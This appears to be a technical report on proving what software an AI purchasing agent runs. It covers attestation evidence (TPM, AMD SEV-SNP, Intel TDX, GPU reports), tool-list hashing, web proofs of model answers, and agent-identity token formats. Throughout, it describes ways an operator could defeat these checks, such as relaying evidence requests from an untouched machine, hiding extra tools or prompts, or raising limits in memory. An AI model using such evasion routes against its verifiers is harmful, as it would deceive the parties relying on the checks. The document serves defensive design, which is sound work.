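| OCC | Aid for examiners | Data and model integrity | Evidence that controls still work | None reported |
| FSB | Voluntary practices | Human approval of riskier actions | What the agent was allowed to do and did | None reported |
| Booth and colleagues | Draft for comment | None | A question about tamper-proof logs | SPIFFE and SPIRE, as options |

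### Evidence about the running system

Supervisors increasingly want records about the system in use. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper on cyber resilience, is a useful sign of this change, but it is not guidance. According to a notice at the front, its questions and suggested safeguards "do not create, change, or signal supervisory requirements".

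Bryan Zhang, whose organisation worked on the paper with the authority, explains in a foreword that its analysis centres on the deployed system instead of the model. The analysis covers what the system can reach, what it is authorised to do and which critical operations it can affect. Zhang also describes checking whether a firm's arrangements still hold as a continuing responsibility. Under that approach, a certificate from last year's audit is weak evidence, even if the audit was excellent.

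The paper also asks firms to control the outcomes of an agent's actions, not only which actions it may take. An agent could place a thousand €900 orders with a fraudulent supplier, each within its permissions, so a supervisor checking outcomes will want spending totals and reconciled accounts as well as an integrity proof.

Integrity proofs fit best with what the paper calls trusted recovery, which means that after an attack a bank should restore confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records as well as get its service running again. If an intruder has been inside the retailer's server for a week, the retailer can reinstall the agent from a clean copy, restart the machine and send the payments company new measurements. If these match the reference values, the payments company has a better reason to accept orders again than the retailer's assurance. The orders from the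 week of the intrusion still need checking one by one.

### Card payments on ordinary phones

Banks and card companies already have to rely on software that runs on other people's devices. A traditional card terminal is a sealed machine built to resist tampering. In 2022 the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for the card industry, published *Mobile Payments on COTS* (MPoC), a standard for taking card payments and PINs on ordinary "commercial off-the-shelf" (COTS) phones and tablets. The shopkeeper owns the phone, chooses its other apps, and may have removed some of the operating system's protections.

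The standard addresses this through "attestation and monitoring". The payment app collects evidence about itself and the phone and sends it to servers run by the payment provider or a contractor. The servers look for signs that somebody has altered the app, broken the operating system's protections, attached a debugging tool or run the app on a simulated phone. The checks run when the app starts and repeatedly while it is in use. If they fail, the servers can refuse to process payments from that phone. A laboratory that the Council recognises must evaluate the product before any of this happens.

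MPoC has force, though it is not law, because the card networks decide which products may connect to them, so a provider that wants to process cards has a reason to comply. The check is also part of the payment process, so a shopkeeper whose phone fails it cannot keep taking payments while somebody considers the report. By contrast, OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach carried on while somebody considered the warnings.

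The evidence from a phone is weaker than a TPM quote from a well-run server. Phones vary widely, so the standard cannot assume that each one contains a security chip the app can use. Much of the evidence comes from software on the phone that an attacker may control. Developers therefore make the app hard to analyse, and the servers monitor for unusual behaviour. Weaker evidence is tolerable here partly because each phone handles modest sums and banks can reverse many fraudulent card payments. It would be less tolerable for an agent that can irreversibly move a million dollars.

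### Programs in gambling machines

Gambling regulators have compared installed software with approved versions for decades, because the operator has an obvious motive to cheat. In 1989, Nevada regulators acted against American Coin, which ran gambling machines in bars and shops, because programs in its video poker machines stopped them from paying the highest jackpots. Players could not have noticed, because those jackpots were rare anyway.

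A test laboratory usually first examines the program that determines the game's results and records a hash or similar signature of the approved version. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private laboratory whose standards many regulators have adopted, requires gambling machines to check their own critical programs and to stop play if the check fails. The machines must also allow an independent check from outside, which inspectors can use when a casino installs a machine and on later visits. Some regulators require a check before the casino pays a very large jackpot. A casino that runs an unapproved program risks a fine or the loss of its licence.

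Online gambling is closer to an agent on a server. GLI's standard for interactive gaming systems, GLI-19, requires the system to verify its critical components at least once every 24 hours and on request, and to report any failure. It also requires a way for a third party to verify the components without relying on the system's own security software, for the same reason that Birkholz and colleagues want to separate the measurer from the software it measures. Someone could still cheat by swapping a program and restoring it between daily checks.

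Independent checkers can also be corrupt. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer whose job at the Nevada Gaming Control Board was to find flaws in gambling software, secretly altered slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. A relying party that delegates checking to a verifier should ask who can change the verifier's software and its list of reference values, and whether one employee can do it alone.

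### Agents that change every week

Both industries make passing the check a condition of doing business, and the same rule is easy to apply to agents. The payments company can refuse orders from an agent whose evidence fails the check, just as a payment provider's servers refuse a phone that fails. Checks triggered by specific events can also be applied to agents. A casino verifies a machine before paying a large jackpot because the potential loss is greatest then, and the payments company could ask for fresh evidence before any order above €5,000 or before a new supplier's first payment.

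Approving every version in advance is harder, because an agent updated weekly has 52 versions a year, while a gambling program may stay the same for years. If an outside review cost $5,000 a version, reviewing them all would add $260,000 a year to the $30,000 cost of proof in the earlier calculation. With the same chance of tampering and the same share caught, the break-even loss would rise from $10 million to about $97 million. If reviewers looked only at changes to the guardrail, and the retailer changed it four times a year, the reviews would cost $20,000 and the break-even loss would be about $17 million. These prices are illustrative, but the gap between the two totals comes mostly from the number of reviews.

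Britain's Gambling Commission divides the testing of online games in a similar way. An approved outside laboratory must test new games and major updates, while a licensed company may test minor updates itself, subject to an annual audit of how it handled them. The retailer could divide approval the same way, with an auditor approving the guardrail and the program that submits orders. The retailer would approve everything else and publish the hash of each version in a transparency log before using it.

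The division is less reliable for agents than for games. A developer can usually tell whether a change affects the odds of a game, and a laboratory can calculate those odds from the program. But one new sentence in an agent's system prompt may alter its behaviour more than a thousand new lines of code. The model may also change without a release by the retailer if another company hosts and updates it. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests that the scope and frequency of validation may depend on how fast a system changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. The payments company would be safer fixing in place the parts that limit damage and assuming that the rest will behave unpredictably.

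New versions can also give an agent new powers. Business Quarter notes that an app that only presents financial information could later gain functions that bring it under financial regulation. Similarly, an agent that could only compare prices may be able to place orders after an update. A relying party should treat any change to an agent's tools or permissions as major, even if it takes only a few lines of code.

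The precedents differ in who issues the reference values, and this may matter more than how often the software changes. In card payments, the company that supplies the app usually also knows which versions to accept, so a weekly update causes little delay. This is safe enough because the likely cheat is the shopkeeper or an intruder, and neither writes the app. The same arrangement would suit a retailer that rents its agent from a software company. But a retailer that writes its own agent would be issuing the reference values for software it has a motive to tamper with. The payments company then needs an outside reviewer, as in gambling, at least for the guardrail.

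## Writing down what must be proved

If the contract only says that the retailer must run "the approved agent", the two companies will soon disagree about what that covers. A better requirement lists the layers of the runtime, gives each one its own reference value and names the party that approves it. If the payments company instead asked for one hash of the whole runtime, the hash would change whenever the retailer reworded a prompt, and nobody could tell from it whether the guardrail had changed too.

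### The layers

The table below covers the retailer's agent. The rates of change are rough estimates and vary between operators.

| Layer | Can the machine measure it? | How often it changes | Who can publish the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes, at start-up | A few times a year | Hardware maker or cloud provider |
| Operating system | Yes, at start-up | Monthly | Whoever builds the system image |
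| Agent program | Yes, before it starts | Weekly | Its developer, or a reviewer who rebuilds it |
| Guardrail | Yes, with its settings | A few times a year | Outside auditor |
| Model weights | Only if the machine holds them | Every few months | Model developer |
| System prompt | Yes, if the text is fixed | Weekly or more often | Operator |
| Tool list | Yes, but remote tools only by description | Weekly, or while the agent runs | Operator, with the relying party's consent to new powers |
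| Access policy | Only if the machine holds it | Monthly | Whoever grants the access |
| Memory | Yes, but there is nothing to compare it with | With every task | Nobody |

The guardrail's €10,000 limit may be stored in a settings file or a database, separate from the program that enforces it. If the requirement lists only the program, somebody could raise the limit to €100,000 without changing the measurement. The requirement should also list the settings.

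The access policy sets which accounts and data the agent may use. It is often on another machine, such as the retailer's login server, in which case evidence from the agent's server doesn't cover it. The payments company can avoid part of this problem by limiting what its own credential permits.

Operators often fill in parts of the system prompt, such as the date, while the agent runs. The machine can measure the fixed template, as long as a measured program fills in the rest.

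Memory means the notes an agent keeps from earlier tasks. They change too often for anyone to approve them, but a false note that a supplier has a new bank account could redirect a payment without altering any approved file. The requirement could be that the agent starts each payment with an empty memory, or that the guardrail checks bank details against a list the agent cannot edit.

### New tools for an unchanged program

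Many agents find new tools while they run, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that this leaves the agent's program file unchanged. The program gives the model a list of tools, reads the model's choice and calls that tool. If the list grows from "search the catalogue" and "submit an order" to include "change a supplier's bank details", the same program can now redirect money, but its hash does not change. In Zhou's own example, an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, and its credentials stay valid.

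Zhou's remedy hashes the complete tool list. Each entry contains a tool's identifier, version, permissions and hash. Software puts the entries into a standard form, so the same list always produces the same hash, and then computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole list. The agent's certificate contains the approved hash, and the agent loses access if its current list produces a different one. Conversations and memories are not part of the list, so ordinary work does not invalidate the certificate.

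In the basic version of this scheme, a check takes about 97 microseconds, but the checker has to see every tool. A more complex version takes 13.8 milliseconds and lets an agent prove specific facts about its tools without revealing the rest. The second version might suit a retailer that does not want the payments company to know which software it buys.

The hash is much weaker for closed-source tools. An open-source tool's entry contains a hash of its source code, but a closed-source tool's entry contains only a hash of its public description, such as its name, version and input format. Its supplier could rewrite the tool without changing the description, and the hash would stay the same. The payments company should not accept such a tool for anything that moves money unless the tool's own host can supply evidence.

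Zhou also assumes that attackers can compromise agents but not the people and organisations that certify them. A dishonest retailer could break that assumption by submitting the approved list for checking while giving the agent a longer one. To prevent this, the program that loads the tools should compute the hash itself, and the machine's evidence should cover that program.

### Where reference values come from

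An auditor reads source code, but the machine measures the program that a build system produces from it, so someone has to show that the two correspond.

A reproducible build does this most convincingly. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so the auditor can build the guardrail independently and publish the hash of the result. The payments company then doesn't have to trust the retailer's build system. Ordinary builds often produce differing files because the build tools insert the date or a folder name, and developers have to find these differences. The retailer could start with the guardrail, which is probably small and seldom changes.

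A signed build record takes less work than repeating the build. The build service signs a statement that it made a file with a certain hash from a certain version of the source, and the relying party trusts the service. PyPI, the main public library of Python software packages, publishes similar records. It calls them attestations, although they describe how a file was built or published and do not involve a security chip.

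The software for TRACE, the evidence standard that OPAQUE promoted after the Hugging Face incident, has such a record. PyPI's *TRACE* page gives each file's SHA-256 hash, the exact source version, and the automated workflow that published the file, and shows that the workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted machine. It also gives an entry number in the transparency log of Sigstore, a public service for signing software. The record marks the source as private at the time, so an outsider could see where the package came from but could not compare it with the source.

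The payments company should accept a reference value only if it appears in an agreed transparency log. The retailer and the auditor should watch the log for releases they did not make, because an intruder who steals a signing key would otherwise go unnoticed. These checks will not catch harmful code that an attacker slips into the source before approval, because the resulting release will have a valid hash, build record and log entry.

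Model weights need a different approach, because nobody can cheaply repeat a training run and get identical numbers. The reference value for an open-weight model is therefore the hash its developer publishes. If the retailer fine-tunes the model or compresses it to save memory, the file's hash changes and the developer's approval no longer applies.

### What an approved update changes

Suppose the retailer adds a tool that cancels orders. The hash of the tool list has to change, and so does the hash of the access policy if the tool needs a new permission. The system prompt will probably change too, because the retailer needs to explain the tool to the model. The guardrail, agent program and weights can stay as they are.

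The retailer should announce these changes in advance, with a new reference value for each affected layer, signed by the party that approves it. If the next evidence also contains a new guardrail hash, the payments company should refuse it until the auditor has approved that change.

Old reference values also need an end date. Without one, an intruder could reinstall an earlier version with a known flaw and still pass the check. The old values can't expire immediately, since a retailer with fifty pods will usually update them a few at a time. Accepting both versions for a day would be reasonable when the update adds a new tool, but too long when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

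### TRACE and its backers

The two companies also need a format for the evidence. One candidate is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE developed it with Microsoft, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. They introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it independently of any vendor.

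The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Poireault reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements, which leaves it unclear who will host it.

PyPI lists TRACE as version 0.1, a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0, so a contract should specify the exact version. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 PyPI downloads within ten weeks as a sign of adoption. But automated test systems often download a package again on every run, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. The figure doesn't show that any operator routinely produces TRACE records or that any relying party checks them.

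### The example record, field by field

TRACE puts its claims into an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a published IETF format for signed statements about a device. The example on PyPI describes an agent that processes payments on a machine with an AMD chip.

| Field | What the example contains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | The version of the TRACE format | Needs no support |
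| `iat` | The time of issue | The software that wrote the record |
| `subject` | The agent's name, in SPIFFE form | The service that issues these names |
| `model` | Anthropic as provider, a model name, a version and a hash of the weights | The software, unless the model's host adds evidence |
| `runtime` | The type of machine, a measurement and an AMD web address | The AMD chip's signature, for the measurement |
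| `policy` | A hash of the rules, their version and the mode "enforce" | The software that applies the rules |
| `data_class` | The label "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the tool-call record and a count of three calls | The software that handled the calls |
| `build_provenance` | The build service, a hash and a grade for the build | The build service's signature |
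| `appraisal` | The result "affirming", the verifier and its policy | The verifier's signature |
| `transparency` | The address of a log entry | The log |
| `cnf` | A public key | The chip, if its report includes a hash of the key |

The hardware signs very little of this. An AMD chip signs a report containing a measurement of what the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch, plus a short piece of data from the software inside it. The chip does not check the rules, count the tool calls or identify the model.

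The other fields can still be trustworthy, but the argument for them is longer. The policy hash can be trusted only if the measurement matches a program that somebody has reviewed, that program computes the hash from the rules it actually enforces, and the key that signs the record never leaves that program. If the retailer can log in and change the program, or if the program copies the hash from a settings file, the retailer can put any value in the field. PyPI's description of every field as "independently verifiable" is therefore too strong.

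The "enforce" mode matters as much as the policy hash, because a guardrail that loaded the right rules but only logged violations would have the right hash and still let a €100,000 order through. The call count can also be wrong, because the hash protects the record of three calls but cannot reveal a fourth that the software left out. No measurement can confirm that somebody was right to label the data "confidential".

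The printed example also lacks some things a relying party would need. It contains the measurement but not the chip's signed report, so the payments company would have to get that report separately or trust the named verifier to have checked it. The AMD address appears to lead to certificates for the chip's signing key, which help to show that the chip is genuine but not which measurement to expect. The issue time, given in seconds since 1970, is 23 June 2025, but the log entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is harmless in an illustration, but a verifier should reject a real record with such a gap.

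### The IETF draft

Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose another set of claims in the same token format. Their draft concentrates on the model, with fields for its name, a hash of its weights, a hash of its architecture, its training data and the privacy protection used in training. Other fields cover the agent's input policy, data retention, owner, capabilities, permitted internet services and list of software components.

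Each hash comes with the name of the hash function that produced it, so an operator can move to a newer function without changing the format. The draft recommends hashing the model file rather than the numbers in memory.

The draft specifies who signs what more carefully than the TRACE example does. It allows a token to contain other tokens, each with its own signature. The owner of the machine can sign for the confidential virtual machine, the operator for the agent, and two model developers for two models. A lead verifier opens the outer token and passes the inner ones to specialist verifiers that have the right keys. If one part fails, the whole token fails, unless the relying party's policy allows an exception. The retailer's auditor could sign for the guardrail in the same way, although the draft has no specific field for a guardrail.

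However, the draft covers less of what an agent can do. It lists capabilities and permitted services as plain text, and leaves attestation of prompts and tools to future work. A measurement also cannot check several of the draft's claims. A retention policy of "none" does not prove that the machine deletes anything, and a hash of the weights does not show which data the developer trained them on.

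No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and it has no formal standing as a standard. Its latest known version, from February 2026, was due to expire on 27 August 2026. An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), has already expired. The payments company therefore cannot just require compliance with "the IETF standard for agents". It could instead copy the definitions it wants into the contract, where they will remain valid whatever happens to the draft.

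### A hash for weights the operator does not hold

The TRACE example contains a hash of a Claude model's weights. Anthropic keeps these weights private and usually serves the model over the internet, so an operator that uses it this way has no weights to hash. The operator's software could copy a hash from a document, but this would only show which model the operator meant to use.

When a model's weights are proprietary and the agent reaches them through a cloud service, the draft by Messous and colleagues recommends giving a model name that the verifier can match against a signed statement from the provider. This claim is weaker than a hash of the weights, but it is more honest because the operator can support it.

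Better evidence about the weights would have to come from the provider's own machines. Anthropic could load the model inside a TEE, use measured software to hash the weights, and return each answer with a signed statement that ties it to that hash. The retailer would just pass the statement on. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) consider such changes typically infeasible for large services, because the provider would have to alter the systems that serve its models.

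A cryptographic proof of the model's computation would avoid the need to trust a chip, but it is far too slow for this job. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, and a modern language model has roughly a million times as many.

The payments company could also test the model from outside. Zhou proposes replay, in which a checker sends recorded inputs to the declared model again and looks for answers that differ more than they should. If a fraction ε of the agent's answers would fail this check, the chance that n randomly chosen answers all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep at least a chance α of passing, a cheat therefore needs

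ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 100 and α = 5%, ε can be at most about 3%. A hundred passes would give the payments company fair confidence that the retailer does not use a cheaper model for most orders, but little evidence against rare substitutions. A retailer that used another model for one order in 200 would pass all 100 checks about 61% of the time, even if the check recognised every substitute.

Replay also depends on a model giving nearly the same answer twice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they did so. If the provider has changed the model behind its usual name, the check still passes, because the replayed answer comes from the changed model too.

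### Proving what a remote model answered

If the payments company cannot verify the weights, it can still ask for proof that an answer came from Anthropic's service. Grigor and colleagues designed VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, for agents whose operator might be dishonest but whose outside services behave as described.

The design starts from an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools and states how to check the output of each. In one example, the document specifies GPT-4o at OpenAI's address and the public key of a notary that will vouch for its answers. It also contains hashes of the small programs that turn the agent's text into a web request and extract the answer from the reply. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so replacing the model or adding a tool creates a different agent.

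The notary's part is a web proof. Ordinary web encryption prevents outsiders from altering a conversation with a server, but it leaves the retailer with no way to convince anyone else what the server sent. The retailer has the session's keys and could have made up the reply. A web proof solves this in four steps:

1. The retailer and the notary set up the encrypted connection to the model's server jointly. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete the session alone.
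2. The retailer sends its request and reads the reply. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to the whole conversation.
4. The retailer reveals selected parts to the payments company, perhaps hiding its password for the service. The payments company checks them against the notary's signature, the server's identity and the agent identity document.

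The server needs no changes, so the method can be used today. An alternative is a TEE proxy, a protected relay that forwards the messages and attests to them. The proxy is faster, but it handles the messages unencrypted, so a flaw in the TEE could expose passwords and private prompts.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for a short request and reply, using models available in 2025.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
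|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

They describe the usual slowdown as less than threefold. That is right for short conversations, but by the 32nd message three of these four models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and the smallest took almost eight times as long. The slowdown grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and a web proof takes longer when there is more text. Summarizing old messages limits this growth. Model size makes little difference, so newer and larger models should not make the proofs much slower.

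The researchers also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to test the method. It collects cryptocurrency prices and prediction-market data through a TEE proxy, since this information is public. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade, and a web proof protects that step because the request contains a password and possibly a private prompt. Each trade comes with evidence that anyone can check. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a web proof, compared with 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy for the model as well. An agent that trades periodically can easily wait the extra 1.6 seconds, and so could the retailer's purchasing agent.

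A dishonest operator can still cheat. The retailer could ask the model ten times which supplier to use and submit only the answer it liked, with a valid proof. It could also hide a prompt that told the model what to reply, so the payments company should insist on seeing the part of the request that contains the system prompt. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not stop anyone from reusing an old proof, and that anyone who stole a notary key could forge proofs.

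The contract for the retailer's agent could therefore require the provider's address and the model's name, with a web proof for each order above €5,000, and leave out the hash of the weights. The web proof would not cover the guardrail, which runs on the retailer's own server after the model has answered, so the guardrail still needs a measurement from that server.

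## Collecting evidence from servers and pods

To measure the guardrail and sign the result, the retailer can rent a confidential virtual machine or use an ordinary server with a TPM. The confidential virtual machine runs only on certain processors, but its evidence is much harder for the cloud provider's staff to defeat.

### From launch to signed report on AMD hardware

In AMD's SEV-SNP, a secure processor does the measuring and signing. It is a small separate computer on the same chip as the main processor, and the hypervisor cannot read its keys. The account by Asad and colleagues translates into seven steps for the retailer's agent:

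1. The auditor works out what measurement the approved machine should produce. A free tool calculates it from the machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, its start-up files and settings, and its number of virtual processors.
2. The retailer has the cloud provider launch the machine. The secure processor hashes the initial memory one page (a small block) at a time, and the final hash is the measurement.
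3. The payments company sends a nonce.
4. Software inside the machine creates a new key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and passes this hash to the secure processor.
5. The secure processor puts the hash, the measurement, its firmware versions and some security settings into a report of about one kilobyte, and signs it.
6. The verifier fetches the certificates for the signing key from AMD. AMD's root key vouches for a key that covers the processor family, and that key vouches for the individual chip's key.
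7. The verifier checks the signature and then the contents. The measurement and the hash from step 4 must be the expected ones, the firmware must be recent enough, and debugging must be off, because a machine in debug mode lets the hypervisor read its memory.

The rule in step 2 resembles the TPM's:

D_new = SHA-384(D_old, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Because the address is part of the calculation, the same code loaded elsewhere in memory gives a different measurement. The measurement also depends on the number of virtual processors, so if the retailer rents eight instead of four, it needs a new reference value for the same software.

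The public key in step 4 stops the retailer from running an altered agent on one machine and forwarding every request for evidence to an untouched machine. Without the key, the payments company could not detect this, because the nonce, signature and measurement would all be correct. With the key in the report, the company can reject any order not signed with the matching private key, which the approved software keeps inside the attested machine.

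The chip derives its signing key from secrets fused into it during manufacture and from its firmware version. A firmware update therefore changes the key, so a verifier can reject signatures from versions with known flaws. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one, and should check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

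These steps reveal an altered machine only after it has started. To prevent it from starting, the auditor can sign an "identity block" that contains the expected measurement. The secure processor compares this with the actual measurement and abandons the launch if they differ. The processor's reports then include a hash of the auditor's key, so the payments company can check for that one key instead of keeping a list of every approved measurement. This saves work when the agent changes every week. Since the same key also approved earlier releases, the payments company should require a minimum version number in the report.

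### Software that arrives after launch

The launch measurement does not cover disks and downloads loaded afterward, so the operator has to add them to the evidence separately. The best method depends on how often the software changes.

Linux's dm-verity feature can protect files that stay fixed between releases, such as the guardrail. The retailer hashes every block of the disk, then hashes those hashes together until only one remains, and puts this last hash in the start-up settings. The secure processor measures these settings at launch, so each new release needs a new measurement. Linux then checks each block as it reads it and refuses any that has changed.

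A measured program can list the hash of downloaded model weights in a document, then hash the document together with the nonce and public key from step 4. This second hash fits in the 64 bytes that AMD's report has for such data, so the document can be any length. The payments company receives the document with the report and recomputes the second hash.

If the agent starts new programs while it runs, the machine needs a register that software can keep extending. AMD's report has no such register, but the virtual machine can contain its own software TPM. SEV-SNP divides the virtual machine into privilege levels, and a small module at the highest level can run the TPM where even the machine's operating system cannot alter it. The secure processor measures this module at launch, so a verifier can use the hardware report to check the TPM, then use the TPM to check what was loaded later.

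Intel's TDX has such registers built in. One register, MRTD, holds the launch measurement, and software can extend four others, called RTMRs, as it would a TPM's. C8s is an open-source system for running Kubernetes on confidential hardware. According to Confidential AI's *c8s* (2026), it identifies the machine's base image by MRTD and two of the RTMRs, and adds the hash of each container image to another RTMR. A verifier can therefore tell whether a container or the operating system has changed, which a single AMD measurement does not allow.

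Signing also differs, because a TDX processor passes its measurements to a separate protected program from Intel, which signs them, and the certificates lead back to Intel instead of AMD. The nonce and public key work the same way. A payments company that accepts both kinds of machine needs two sets of checking software and reference values for the same agent.

### An ordinary server with a TPM

Most business servers already contain a TPM, so the retailer may not need new hardware. After the server starts, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture continues the hash chain. It hashes files before the system uses them, extends a TPM register and logs each hash with its file name.

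The server loses little speed, because Linux normally hashes a file on first use and again only if it changes. Keeping the reference values up to date is a bigger burden. A general-purpose server may load thousands of files, and one security update can replace hundreds of them. Somebody has to add the new hashes to the verifier's list before the update, or a server that nobody has tampered with will fail the check. The retailer can reduce this work by removing every program the agent does not need.

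The log is more detailed than AMD's single measurement and includes programs that start weeks after launch, but its coverage depends on how the retailer configures it. Many agents are Python programs, which another program called an interpreter reads and runs. If Linux measures only the programs it executes, the log will record the approved interpreter but may leave out the agent's own code. The retailer has to add rules to measure that code and the settings file that contains the €10,000 limit.

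The administrator is a bigger problem. A TPM isolates nothing, so an administrator can attach a debugger to the running guardrail and raise the limit in memory. The log might show that somebody started a debugger, but not what they did with it. To address this, the retailer can offer an approved system with no administrator login. But on a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider usually runs the TPM as software, so the provider could both alter the agent and forge the evidence.

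TPM evidence is therefore useful against careless updates and intruders who replace files. It is a poor defence against an operator who wants to cheat, so the payments company should not rely on it alone if the retailer administers the server and has a motive to raise the limit.

### A GPU's separate report

The retailer's agent uses a model on another company's computers, so its server needs no GPU. If the retailer switched to an open-weight model on rented GPUs, the processor's report would not cover the GPUs. A recent NVIDIA GPU has a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between it and the processor, and it signs a separate report about its hardware and firmware. That report does not contain a hash of the model's weights, so a measured program still has to supply one.

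Genuine reports from a processor and a GPU do not prove that the two chips work together. The retailer could send a report from a GPU in confidential mode while the agent used a different GPU. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier issues a fresh nonce for evidence that covers both chips. This rules out old reports, but two unconnected machines could each return a report with the same nonce.

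The measured software inside the virtual machine has to link the GPU's report to the processor's. It opens the encrypted session with the GPU, checks the GPU's report, and refuses to load the model if the check fails. It can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the 64 bytes that the processor signs. The payments company can then rely on the link because the processor has measured the software that made it.

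Products do not yet support GPU attestation well. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, a guide to confidential containers on its version of Kubernetes, classes NVIDIA GPU attestation as a preview without the usual production support. C8s has software that can check GPU evidence, but Confidential AI acknowledges that version 0.2.4 does not collect this evidence from pods or require it before issuing a certificate. A certificate from that version therefore provides no evidence about the GPU.

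### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell GPUs

Confidential mode slows a model down because the chips have to encrypt what they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. Each workload ran once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on, and again with both off, using the same disks and model files. The workloads were text generation with seven language models and training of two others.

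| Workload | GPUs | Software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 | As released | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 | As released, without overlapping steps | 2–3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once | 1 | Patched | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | Patched | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | Patched | 1.5% |
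| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | Patched | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Tuned for training | 12% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Tuned for training | About 20% |

Delays followed the same pattern as throughput. With 64 requests at once, Qwen3-8B took 409 milliseconds instead of 259 to produce its first token (a word or part of a word), and 8.28 milliseconds instead of 5.48 for each later token. Nemotron took 1,454 milliseconds instead of 1,421 for the first token, and 22.17 instead of 21.81 for each later one.

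On a single GPU, most of the loss is waiting time. Every command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. One widely used program for serving models sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the expected delay per step is

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds

and the measured delay was 2.28. Software can avoid most of this by recording the commands once and sending them as a batch. Qwen3-8B suffered from another kind of waiting. Normally the GPU starts its next step while it copies the last token back to the processor, but in confidential mode it has to finish the copy first. The patch hands the copying to a separate worker, which lets the GPU carry on.

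Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds further overhead, which took 10% to 18% of their bandwidth in most tests. Software cannot remove this overhead, but spreading a model over fewer GPUs reduces it. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much on four GPUs as on eight and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

Asad and Grunseid's headline figure for text generation, a loss of 1% to 3%, applies better to chatbots than to agents. Most of the encrypted traffic between GPUs occurs while the model processes its input, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A purchasing agent may process a long invoice and output only one short tool call. If its model needs several GPUs, the 14% result is a more cautious estimate.

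Suppose the retailer spends $100,000 a year on GPUs and wants to keep its throughput. Making up a 3% loss would add about $3,100 a year, a 14% loss about $16,300 and a 39% loss about $64,000. The last figure is more than twice the $30,000 yearly cost of proof in the earlier break-even calculation, so the retailer should check which software version it runs before it quotes a price.

The benchmark comes from employees of Confidential AI, which sells confidential hosting and so has an interest in showing small losses, though they also published unflattering results. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, and the same eight-GPU workload lost 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another before repeated runs settled near 3%. They did not time attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine, which matter more for pods that run for only a few minutes.

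### Why a hardware report does not identify a pod

A Kubernetes cluster consists of physical or virtual machines called nodes. Its control plane, a set of central management programs, decides which node runs each pod, and a program on that node called the kubelet starts the pod's containers. The hardware measures a node when the node launches, before anyone knows which pods will run there.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the report from a confidential node covers the kubelet but none of the containers, so two pods running different programs on the same node have the same attestation. If the payments company released its credential based on that report alone, any pod on such a node could obtain it.

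Even when each pod has its own confidential virtual machine, the measurement may not identify what the pod is running, because the machine downloads its container image after launch. A pod with the retailer's guardrail and a pod with a video game can start from the same base system and produce the same measurement. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs pods this way, warns in its documentation that two parties' workloads could produce interchangeable reports if pods can request reports directly. A relying party therefore needs something that ties the measured base system to particular images and settings.

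### A protected machine per pod or an approved list per node

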